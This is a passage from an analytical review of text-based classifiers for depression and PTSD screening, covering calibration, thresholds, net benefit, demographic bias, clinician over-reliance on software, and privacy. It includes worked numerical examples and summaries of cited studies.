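The claim that these models match the PHQ-9 has a more basic problem, because nearly all the studies used the PHQ-9 or a similar questionnaire as their reference standard. By that standard the questionnaire is always correct, so a classifier that agrees with it 85% of the time must score lower. To support the claim, Arias de la Torre and colleagues compare how well the classifiers agreed with questionnaires to published figures on how well questionnaires agree with other standards, so the two sets of figures have different reference standards.

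Suppose a questionnaire finds 85% of people whom clinicians diagnose with depression, and a classifier finds 85% of people who score high on the questionnaire. If the two make their errors independently, and 15% of the people with low scores also get a flag from the classifier, the classifier finds

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 \approx 0.75$$

or 75% of the people with a clinical diagnosis. It could do better than that if it picks up signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, but a study without clinical interviews can't show this.

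Arias de la Torre and colleagues recognize most of these limits. They call for clinical interviews as the reference, more representative participants and tests on outside data. They also note that only two of the ten studies included a detailed error analysis. In those two, some models flagged healthy people who told emotional stories, and others gave depressed people scores that were too low because the training data contained few severe cases.

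Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that text models can often reproduce a questionnaire's result for people similar to those in the training data. To show that a classifier is as good as the questionnaire, researchers would have to assess the same people with both methods and a clinical interview, then compare each method's results with the interview's. The closest evidence from the trauma studies is the Paris result, where the questionnaire reached about 0.80 and the language model 0.69.

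## Setting a threshold for the population to be screened

A classifier that stays accurate on new patients still needs a threshold. A threshold that works well on a test set can fail in a clinic, because many test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, while in a clinic perhaps one person in twenty has the condition.

### Predictive value and prevalence

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 5% have depression. A classifier with 96% sensitivity and specificity flags 480 of the 500 people with depression. It also flags 380 (4%) of the 9,500 people without it. The positive predictive value is therefore 480 out of 860, or 56%. On a balanced test set, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 96%.

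If both rates are 80%, the classifier flags 400 people with depression and 1,900 without it, and the value falls to 17%. In general, for a prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

| Prevalence | PPV, both rates 96% | PPV, both rates 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 56% | 17% |
| 10% | 73% | 31% |
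| 30% | 91% | 63% |
| 50% | 96% | 80% |

Half of PREVIA's flags were false alarms in a group where 30% developed PTSD. With the same error rates, 89% of its flags would be false alarms in a population where 5% develop PTSD.

When a condition is rare, a classifier's positive predictive value depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising the weaker classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 17% to 21%, while raising its specificity to 96% instead would increase its predictive value to 51%.

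These calculations assume that the classifier's error rates will be the same in the clinic as on the forum posts used to test it, which is optimistic. Clinic patients without depression include people who are grieving, in pain or short of sleep, and their accounts are harder to distinguish from those of depressed patients than a forum post about cooking is.

### Calibration

To choose a sensible threshold, a clinic has to know how likely people with a given score are to have the condition. A classifier is well calibrated if about 30% of the people who score around 0.3 have the condition, and likewise for every other score. Researchers check this with a reliability plot. They sort people into bins by score, then plot the share of each bin that has the condition against the bin's average score. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show that the scores are too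 high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ people, with an average score of $s_m$ and an observed share of $o_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert o_m - s_m \rvert$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 people.

| People | Average score | Share with the condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.01 |
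| 100 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.30 |

The scores are 30 points too high for the people with the highest scores, whom the clinic would flag, even though the ECE is only 0.053. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports an error of 0.04 and includes a calibration plot, which shows that some of the model's scores were too low. Such plots are rare, and Arias de la Torre and colleagues found one in only one of the ten studies they examined.

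Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If 5% of people have depression, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who have depression from those who don't.

#### Temperature scaling

Fine-tuned models are often over-confident, meaning their scores are too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing $z$, the number that goes into the sigmoid function, by a constant $T$. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled texts they kept out of training. With $T = 1.5$, the crash account's $z$ falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and its score from 0.77 to 0.69. When there are only two categories, scaling never changes how a classifier ranks people.

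All twelve models that Boulila and colleagues trained were over-confident on posts from their own collection, with fitted temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52. Temperature scaling brought every model's expected calibration error to about 0.01 or less. Averaging three scaled models then made the combined scores slightly under-confident. This can happen because averaging produces less extreme scores when the models disagree, even though the combination is right more often than the individual models. A second temperature of 0.886 corrected this and cut the error from 0.0063 to 0.0033. That final error mainly reflects the suicidal-ideation posts, which made up 85% of the test set. Measured separately for each category, the error was 0.0106.

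The same combination was over-confident on posts from another Reddit collection, with an error of 0.066. Refitting the temperature on 892 of those posts halved the error to 0.033, which was still ten times the error on the original collection.

*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026) reports a much worse failure. Pall and Yadav trained four models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets from other sources. The table shows the results for BERT.

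| Test data | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 93% | 0.984 | 0.060 |
| Reddit comments | 75% | 0.645 | 0.229 |
| Tweets | 46% | 0.596 | 0.506 |

BERT was right on less than half of the tweets, but its average confidence was about 97% if it was over-confident at every score level. Temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error across models and platforms from 0.364 to 0.044, so the scores reflected the models' accuracy more closely. AUC barely changed, which means the models were still poor at telling the classes apart.

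Pall and Yadav also used the same few hundred labelled texts to train BERT further instead of for scaling, which raised its AUC on tweets from 0.598 to 0.770. Local labels may therefore be more useful for training than for scaling, although the retrained model then needs its own test.

Part of the failure probably comes from the labels. The outside texts were labeled for emotion, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression and anger as stress. They argue that this conversion can't explain the decline, because other groupings of the categories gave similar results. But every grouping used the same emotion labels, and a sad tweet is weak evidence of depression.

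With two categories, temperature scaling also can't correct scores that are nearly all too high, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can correct them, because it adds a constant to $z$ as well as rescaling it. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares the two methods on language models' ratings of emotion in texts. In one case, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.39, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01.

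### Correcting a score for prevalence

Scores are also too high when a classifier trained on balanced data moves to a clinic where few people have the condition. If the prevalence is $\pi_{\text{train}}$ in the training data and $\pi_{\text{clinic}}$ in the clinic, the correction is

$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{clinic}}/(1-\pi_{\text{clinic}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

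A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 1 in balanced training data and 1 to 19 at a prevalence of 5%. The corrected odds are 9/19, or 0.47, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.47}{1+0.47} \approx 0.32$$

A person who scores 0.90 has about a 32% chance of having the condition. The person who wrote about the crash scored 0.77, which corresponds to a 15% chance. The chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.95.

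The result is sensitive to prevalence. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the condition instead of 5%, a patient who scores 0.90 has a 50% probability of having it.

The correction assumes that the scores were well calibrated for the training data. It also assumes that people with the condition write the same way in both settings, and that people without it do too. This second assumption is plausible for two similar clinics, but not if the training data came from a forum and the classifier is used in a clinic. In that case the corrected score is only a first guess, which the clinic has to check against interviews with its own patients.

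### Weighing a missed case against a false flag

Suppose a person has a probability $p$ of having the condition, missing a case does harm $M$, and flagging someone without the condition does harm $F$. Not flagging this person does an expected harm of $pM$, and flagging them does $(1-p)F$. Flagging is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary assessment, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of having the condition is above 1/10, or 10%. The ratio of harms can also be calculated from the threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20% implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19 (*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility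 of diagnostic tests*).

When a classifier trained on balanced data is used at 5% prevalence, an uncorrected score of 0.5 means a 5% chance of illness. A clinic that keeps the default threshold of 0.5 is therefore implicitly treating a missed case as 19 times as harmful as a false flag. If a missed case is considered nine times as harmful, the threshold on the uncorrected score should be 0.68.

#### Net benefit

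Net benefit measures whether screening with a classifier does more good than harm. For a threshold probability $p_t$, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true flags}}{n} - \frac{\text{false flags}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

At a threshold probability of 10%, each false flag costs one ninth as much as a true flag gains. The classifier with both rates at 80% then has a net benefit of

$$\frac{400}{10{,}000} - \frac{1{,}900}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.019$$

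Using the classifier has the same net benefit as finding 189 of the 500 cases with no false flags. Flagging everyone finds all 500 cases but adds 9,500 false flags, for a net benefit of −0.056. Flagging no one has a net benefit of 0, so using the classifier is the best of the three options.

That conclusion depends on the harm ratio. The next table gives net benefit in cases per 10,000 people, assuming each classifier flags the same people at every ratio.

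| Harm of a missed case, in false flags | Both rates 80% | Both rates 96% | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −75 | 385 | −1,875 | 0 |
| 9 | 189 | 438 | −556 | 0 |
| 19 | 300 | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 381 | 476 | 404 | 0 |

The weaker classifier is worth using only when the threshold probability lies between 1.3%, the share of unflagged people who have depression, and 17%, its positive predictive value. If a missed case is only four times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold is 20%, and using the classifier does more harm than flagging no one. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and the clinic should skip the classifier and assess everybody.

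Counts from a balanced test set can't go directly into this formula, because the set has too few people without the condition. At 5% prevalence, each person without the condition has to count 19 times. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same point about medical studies that include only a sample of the healthy people.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends publishing one alongside the AUC and a calibration plot. It advises against F1 for clinical decisions because F1 does not count the people a model correctly leaves unflagged, who are most of the population in screening.

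### Fixing the threshold before the test

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, show that a default threshold can work badly. Their models used survey answers, not text, to identify people who had ever misused prescription opioids, 11.7% of the sample. At the default threshold of 0.5, one model was 86.7% accurate but missed 61.5% of the cases.

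Washton and Toma tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on a validation set, chose the one with the highest F1, and applied it unchanged to the test set. They were right to fix the threshold before testing, but they did not directly use the weighting from training, which counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm, when choosing it.

Choosing the threshold on the test set makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a test set has ten people with depression and one of them scores just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would detect that person and raise sensitivity by ten percentage points. In the next group of patients, the borderline scores will fall elsewhere, and the same change may not improve sensitivity.

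*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect with real questionnaire scores. The researchers treated 44,503 people as the full population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample, they picked the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the full population, that cutoff was 8.

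| People per sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | – | 4.9 points |
| 500 | – | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

When the researchers used a cutoff of 8 in every sample, average sensitivity was within one percentage point of the true value at all sample sizes. Specificity was hardly affected either way, because only about one person in ten had depression, so the estimates for the rest were more stable. A classifier's score has many more possible cutoffs than a questionnaire's 28, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller for classifiers. Many patient studies of text classifiers have fewer than 200 participants.

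### Nine questions or a narrative

For depression, the obvious alternative to a text classifier is the PHQ-9. The best evidence on its accuracy comes from *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), which pooled individual data from 100 studies. In the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews (11,234 participants), a cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (82% to 87%). The AUC was 0.90.

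The table applies their results to the clinic with 10,000 patients and 5% prevalence. The last column gives net benefit, measured in cases, assuming a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false flag.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | PPV | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 53% | 490 | 4,465 | 10% | −6 |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 460 | 2,470 | 16% | 186 |
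| 10 | 85% | 85% | 425 | 1,425 | 23% | 267 |
| 11 | 81% | 88% | 405 | 1,140 | 26% | 278 |
| 13 | 67% | 93% | 335 | 665 | 34% | 261 |
| 15 | 52% | 96% | 260 | 380 | 41% | 218 |

Low prevalence causes the same problem for the questionnaire as for a classifier, and three quarters of the questionnaire's flags at the usual cutoff are false. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cutoff with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, and would ideally weigh the benefits and harms at every cutoff. The results for cutoffs of 10 to 13 are too close to tell apart, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

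The PHQ-9's accuracy also varies with the setting and the reference standard. Its sensitivity at a cutoff of 10 was only 64% against fully structured interviews. Its specificity against semi-structured interviews was 89% among people with no current diagnosis or treatment, the group a clinic would screen. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* found sensitivities from 27% to 95% across 27 tests of the questionnaire in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because the cutoffs ranged from 4 to 15. A clinic should therefore check the questionnaire's accuracy locally too.

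Net benefit counts every case found as a gain, which is correct only if detection helps the patient. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial comparing screening with the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 to no screening. It found no benefit, but fewer than 40 people in each screened group had a positive result, too few to show whether screening helps.

#### People who can answer the questions

For a patient who is willing to answer nine questions, a classifier has to outperform a free questionnaire that takes a few minutes. The classifier with both rates at 80% does not, since its net benefit is 189 cases and the questionnaire's is 267. A classifier with both rates at 96% would easily outperform the questionnaire, but rates that high come from tests against forum labels. In the Paris interviews, a standard questionnaire identified PTSD better than the language model did.

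Text might still help as a second step. Suppose the classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity reads accounts by the 1,850 people whom the PHQ-9 flags at a cutoff of 10, and the clinic assesses only those the classifier also flags. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the clinic would assess 625 people, 340 with depression and 285 without it. Raising the PHQ-9 cutoff to 13 instead would keep about as many people with depression but also flag 665 people without it, so the clinic would have to assess 1,000 people, 375 more than with the classifier.

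However, unrelated errors are the best case. A healthy parent with a newborn may report exhaustion on the form and describe it in the narrative, and both tests would then wrongly flag the parent. Kaliosis and colleagues found that adding GPT-5's ratings to people's own questionnaire scores only slightly improved predictions of later PTSD symptoms.

#### People who don't fill in forms

The case for screening from text is stronger when patients would not answer a questionnaire. Arias de la Torre and colleagues point out that ordinary care already produces much of the language a classifier could use, and that software can capture and analyze it automatically. A patient who skips a form may still explain to a nurse what happened. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes a version of net benefit that subtracts the burden of the test, and this burden is small for patients if the text already exists.

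The break-even point is easy to calculate. If only a share $c$ of patients complete the PHQ-9, and they are typical of all patients, its net benefit falls from 267 cases to $267c$. A classifier with both rates at 80% that reads an account from everyone has a net benefit of 189. It does better when

$$c < \frac{189}{267} \approx 0.71$$

so it would be the better choice in a clinic where fewer than about 70% of patients complete the form.

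Real classifiers may not reach 80%. The fine-tuned model that Zhu and colleagues tested against structured interviews found 79% of people with depression, but its published results imply a specificity of only about 60%. In the clinic with 5% prevalence, it would find 395 cases and raise about 3,800 false flags. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false flag, the model's net benefit is around zero or slightly below. A questionnaire that only a quarter of patients complete would do more good.

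## Harms from wrong flags, missed cases and misuse

Net benefit assigns a fixed value to each missed case and each false flag, but the harm from each depends on how staff respond. The clinic screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have depression, using a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Four invented patients illustrate the classifier's possible results.

| Patient | Has depression | Flagged | Patients with this result |
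|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | 400 |
| Ben | No | Yes | 1,900 |
| Chloe | Yes | No | 100 |
| David | No | No | 7,600 |

### Four patients

#### Ana, correctly flagged

A nurse sees Ana's flag and books an assessment, and a clinician confirms depression. She benefits if this gets her effective treatment sooner.

Evidence on how staff respond comes mainly from questionnaires, and it shows that the same answer can lead to different care depending on how it reaches staff. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality* (Sattler, 2024) examined 1,683 records from 33 Californian clinics, all for patients who had reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead on the PHQ-9. Compared with patients who filled in the form at the clinic, those who filled it in online before the visit had 2.4 times the odds of completing a structured suicide assessment, but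 77% lower odds of a referral to psychiatry. Milder illness probably does not explain the lower referral odds, because people with moderate to severe depression were more likely to use the online form.

#### Ben, wrongly flagged

Ben has a newborn and was wrongly flagged after writing about being exhausted. He loses time to an assessment, may worry about the result, and could end up with a diagnosis or treatment he doesn't need.

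DISCOVER, a German trial of online depression screening, enrolled people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and had no depression diagnosis or treatment in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, standard feedback or feedback tailored to their answers. In telephone interviews a few days later, 306 of 820 people (37%) did not meet the criteria for major depression, so their questionnaire results were false positives.

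According to *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025), 3.5% to 4.9% of each group were misdiagnosed and 7.2% to 8.3% received the wrong treatment. The denominators include people who did have depression, so the rates among false positives alone are higher.

| | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 109 | 102 | 95 |
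| Reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout within six months | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Started psychotherapy or medication within six months | 24 | 19 | 21 |

About one in nine reported a diagnosis, and one in five started treatment. Feedback probably caused little of this, since the rates were similar among people who got no feedback. Some of these people may have needed treatment for another condition. But the trial gave results only to participants, while Ben's flag goes to staff who can diagnose and prescribe, so his risk may be higher.

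One result was more worrying. A month after screening, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got standard feedback, 8.1% of those who got tailored feedback and 6.4% of those who got none. The difference between standard and no feedback was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it was one of 16 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

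$$1-0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

At six months there was no significant difference. The finding may be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to send people an automated result without offering them someone to talk to.

#### Chloe, missed

A depressed patient who writes only about a dispute with her landlord may get a low score from the classifier. If staff ignore low scores, she gets the same care as she would without the classifier, but if the score reassures them, she may wait longer. This could have happened to the severe patients in the Kingston clinic whom the software rated as moderate.

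Algorithms that predict suicide risk also miss cases. The Daily Star's *Can AI predict suicide?* describes a study in *PLOS Medicine* in which algorithms gave a "low risk" label to many people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Clinical guidelines already advise against basing treatment on such predictions alone.

Missed cases are hard to count because staff have no reason to interview people without a flag. In this clinic, 100 of the 7,700 unflagged patients have depression. If staff interviewed 200 unflagged patients at random, they would expect to find two or three cases and would have a 7% chance of finding none.

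#### David, correctly cleared

Suppose David is healthy and the classifier doesn't flag him. This saves him an assessment only if the clinic would otherwise have assessed everyone. Compared with no screening, he gains almost nothing, and the clinic has analyzed his writing for signs of mental illness.

His all-clear also covers only depression. The woman who wrote about the crash has PTSD without depression, so an accurate depression classifier would not flag her, even though she needs help.

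### Differences between groups

The four results may not be equally common in every group. Few developers can check this, since only 5.5% of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed gave participants' race, ethnicity or cultural background. Only 17.4% gave age, and 15.9% gave sex or gender.

#### Race

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 depression scores of 868 US users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but there was no such relationship among Black participants. Five of 23 negative-emotion topics, including worthlessness and despair, were also associated with depression only among White participants.

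Rai and colleagues then trained models on each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Model | Trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics | Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT vectors | White users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
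| BERT vectors | Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With 434 people in each group, the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Training on Black users' posts did not close the gap, so adding more of them to the training data may not be enough.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questions Rai and colleagues' results because the models trained on Black users' posts did better on White users. That is odd, but the differences (0.20 against 0.13, and 0.16 against 0.06) could be due to chance. Wang's stronger objection is that Rai and colleagues used BERT's vectors without fine-tuning the model, so they can't conclude that depression doesn't affect Black people's language.

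De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that Black users may have more reason to keep distress out of public Facebook posts if they expect prejudice. Therapy sessions or private messages might reveal more of it.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports a different pattern in the DAIC-WOZ interview transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, given one example, had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. But only nine African American participants had depression, so this is weak evidence that the gap disappears in private settings.

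Junias and colleagues also fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa and tried two ways of making it fairer. One trained the model on whichever group it did worst on, and the other penalized differences between groups. The table shows the share of depressed people each version found, followed by the share of people without depression it wrongly flagged, which can be calculated from the published results.

| Group | People with depression | Original model | Focus on worst group | Penalty for differences |
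|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 | 46% / 4% | 74% / 29% | 98% / 85% |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0% / 0% | 88% / 31% | 100% / 84% |
| White | 21 | 71% / 20% | 63% / 33% | 98% / 84% |

The original model missed all three depressed Hispanic participants, but a model with a true sensitivity of 50% would do so by chance one time in eight.

The last column shows how a fairness score can mislead. Junias and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the share of depressed people the model correctly flagged in each group. The penalized model scored almost perfectly because it flagged nearly everyone, including about 84% of the people without depression. A fairness check therefore also has to compare false alarms between groups.

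#### Sex, age and ethnicity in larger samples

Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) had far more data in *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*. Their company, Ellipsis Health, trained a model on transcripts of people's spoken answers and tested it on about 3,000 other people, using the PHQ-8 as the label. The AUC was 0.83 for both women and men. By ethnicity, it was 0.83 for White, 0.82 for African American and 0.79 for Hispanic participants.

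But error rates can differ between groups even when AUCs are similar. Specificity was 75% for White participants and 63% for African American participants, meaning that 25% of White participants without depression would be wrongly flagged, compared with 37% of African American participants without depression. Rutowski and colleagues attribute irregularities in these figures to small numbers. However, if about three quarters of the 244 African American participants were not depressed, the margin of error is only about seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 or 13 points.

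The model was less accurate for older people. In a separate group from a retirement community, the AUC was 0.78 for ages 46 to 65 and 0.69 above 65. Most of the training data came from younger adults, but speech-recognition errors may also have contributed.

In a later test, the company's technology did not perform clearly worse for any group examined. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, analyzed 2,007 calls between health-plan members and case managers. Agreement with the PHQ-8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 across groups defined by age, sex and social vulnerability. The records did not include race. The model used the sound of people's voices as well as their words, so the result does not apply directly to written text.

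#### Dialect and second languages

The closest evidence on dialect comes from emotion detection. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. All the labels for tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) came from African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. Profanity influenced the models more than it influenced the AAVE speakers, who could presumably recognize friendly uses. There were only three of these speakers, so the exact rates are uncertain. A mental-health classifier that treats angry language as a symptom could make the same mistake.

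Models can also underrate depression more often in one language than in another. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o rated depression too low in 18.5% of cases in English and 21.7% in Chinese. For Qwen3, the figures were 12.4% and 15.4%.

Classifiers may also misjudge people writing in a second language, though there is little direct evidence about this. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) found that detection software mistook essays by non-native speakers for AI-written text because their vocabulary was less varied. A depression classifier could similarly mistake a limited vocabulary for the flat, repetitive language of some depressed people. Developers should test for this error before using a classifier in a clinic with many immigrants.

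### Do clinicians correct the score?

Developers often rely on clinicians to catch these errors, but the evidence from mental health is not reassuring. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports that psychiatrists rated incorrect AI-generated information less favorably than correct information. But it also cites an earlier study in which psychiatrists made less accurate treatment decisions after seeing wrong antidepressant recommendations, even though they found those recommendations less useful. Clinicians may therefore be influenced by advice even when they recognize that it is poor.

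The effect can be very large in other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and reading a mammogram differs from interviewing a patient, so these numbers don't carry over to mental health.

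In this clinic, five of every six flags are false, so staff might learn to dismiss them, including Ana's. Staff would also learn to trust low scores, which are right about 99% of the time, and this would make Chloe's case harder to catch. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls such a miss an omission error, in which a professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

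Explaining why a classifier flagged someone may help. Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020) describes a survey of 139 mental-health clinicians, over 94% of whom wanted to know which features had led to a suicide-risk flag. The researchers warned that these features may have no causal connection with suicide risk, so they aren't necessarily good targets for treatment. For example, if a classifier flags a patient because he often writes "I", advising him to write it less would be pointless.

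As a simple precaution, clinicians can record their own judgment before seeing the score, as the psychiatrist in Kingston effectively did. The clinic can then see how often the score changes a decision and whether it changes it for the better.

### Text written for another purpose

All 10,000 patients give up some privacy, whatever their result. PREVIA, for example, uses patients' answers to a question about how they were injured. Patients who answer it expect treatment for the injury, and probably don't expect a prediction about their mental health.

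The calls that Karlin and colleagues studied show how easily data can be reused for a new purpose. Members had agreed to be recorded "for quality and training purposes". Their health plan later gave the recordings to Ellipsis Health, which tested its depression model on them. Software removed identifying details, and the organization's data committee approved the project. An ethics board classified it as quality improvement, which exempted it from ongoing review. Members knew that depression was a topic because they had answered the PHQ-9 during the calls, but the model analyzed the rest of the conversation.

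The results of this test did not affect anyone's care, but in routine use the same method could let an insurer estimate depression from any recorded call. US health insurers generally can't charge people more for an existing illness, but life and disability insurers often can. An employer could run a classifier on staff messages, and a manager who saw Ben's false flag might pass him over for promotion without telling him why.

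The law only partly protects people from misuse of this screening. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors, but generally not to employers that scan staff messages. The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but the ban does not cover inferences from the content of typed text.

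A clinic should ask for separate consent to the screening, explain who will see the score and how long the clinic will keep it, and offer the same care to people who refuse. Asking for consent may change how people write, because they will know that software will look for depression. Developers therefore need to test the classifier on accounts from people who knew about the screening when they wrote.

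#### Monitoring pupils

Schools already use such software on a large scale. Gaggle, a US company, scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. Its staff review the flagged material before alerting the school.

In 2025 the Associated Press analyzed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework. Some of the others may have concerned pupils who needed help. The alerts covered many kinds of danger, so these figures don't measure the software's accuracy for suicide risk. The records also don't show how many at-risk pupils it missed.

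People also disagree about what counts as help. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 monitoring alerts about pupils in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations over four years. Hospitalization may have saved some pupils' lives, but it can also be traumatic, and the count doesn't show who benefited. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2023 that there was little evidence of the benefits or harms of such monitoring.

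Pupils' documents can also leak. In Vancouver, Washington, journalists who requested records about the software received access to almost 3,500 pupil documents that the district had not redacted. A pupil who learns of this may stop writing about suicidal thoughts on a school computer, including to a teacher who could help.

### Does accurate screening help patients?

DISCOVER mainly tested whether telling people their screening result reduced their depressive symptoms. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening* reports how far the average PHQ-9 score had fallen after six months among those of the 1,178 participants who returned for at least one follow-up.

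| Group | Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.4 | 2.9 to 4.0 |
| Standard feedback | 3.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Tailored feedback | 3.7 | 3.2 to 4.3 |

The differences were not significant, and feedback did not lead more people to seek help or start treatment. The trial was large enough that an average benefit of much more than one point is unlikely. An earlier trial by Batterham and colleagues, cited in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, also found no evidence that feedback increased treatment or reduced depression.

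The group without feedback improved by 3.4 points. People who score high on a given day tend to score lower later, since symptoms fluctuate and some episodes end on their own. A clinic that compared its flagged patients' scores before and after screening would see a similar improvement even if the screening had no effect.

Poor access to care doesn't fully explain DISCOVER's result, although supporters of screening reasonably argue that screening can work only where patients can get care. German health insurance covers psychotherapy, and the feedback included a link for booking an appointment within two weeks. Of the participants assigned to feedback, 95% opened it, but only a third of those clicked on anything in it.

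Most people also learned little from the feedback. Before they saw it, 41% thought they had depression and another 46% thought they might. A flag in a clinic could do more good because it informs staff, who may not have suspected anything. Neither trial tested this, and both used questionnaires, so it is still unknown whether patients do better when staff receive flags from a text classifier.

How much a flag helps patients depends heavily on what happens after it. As an invented example, suppose 400 patients are in Ana's position and staff don't yet know about 200 of them. Of those 200, 100 attend an assessment, 60 start treatment, and 12 recover who otherwise would not have. Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 96% would increase the number of these recoveries from 12 to about 14. Getting 90% of flagged patients to attend, perhaps by having a nurse phone them and book the appointment,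 would increase it to about 22. The clinic would also have to assess many more people like Ben, so it would need enough staff to see them.

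## What validation and approval clinical use would require

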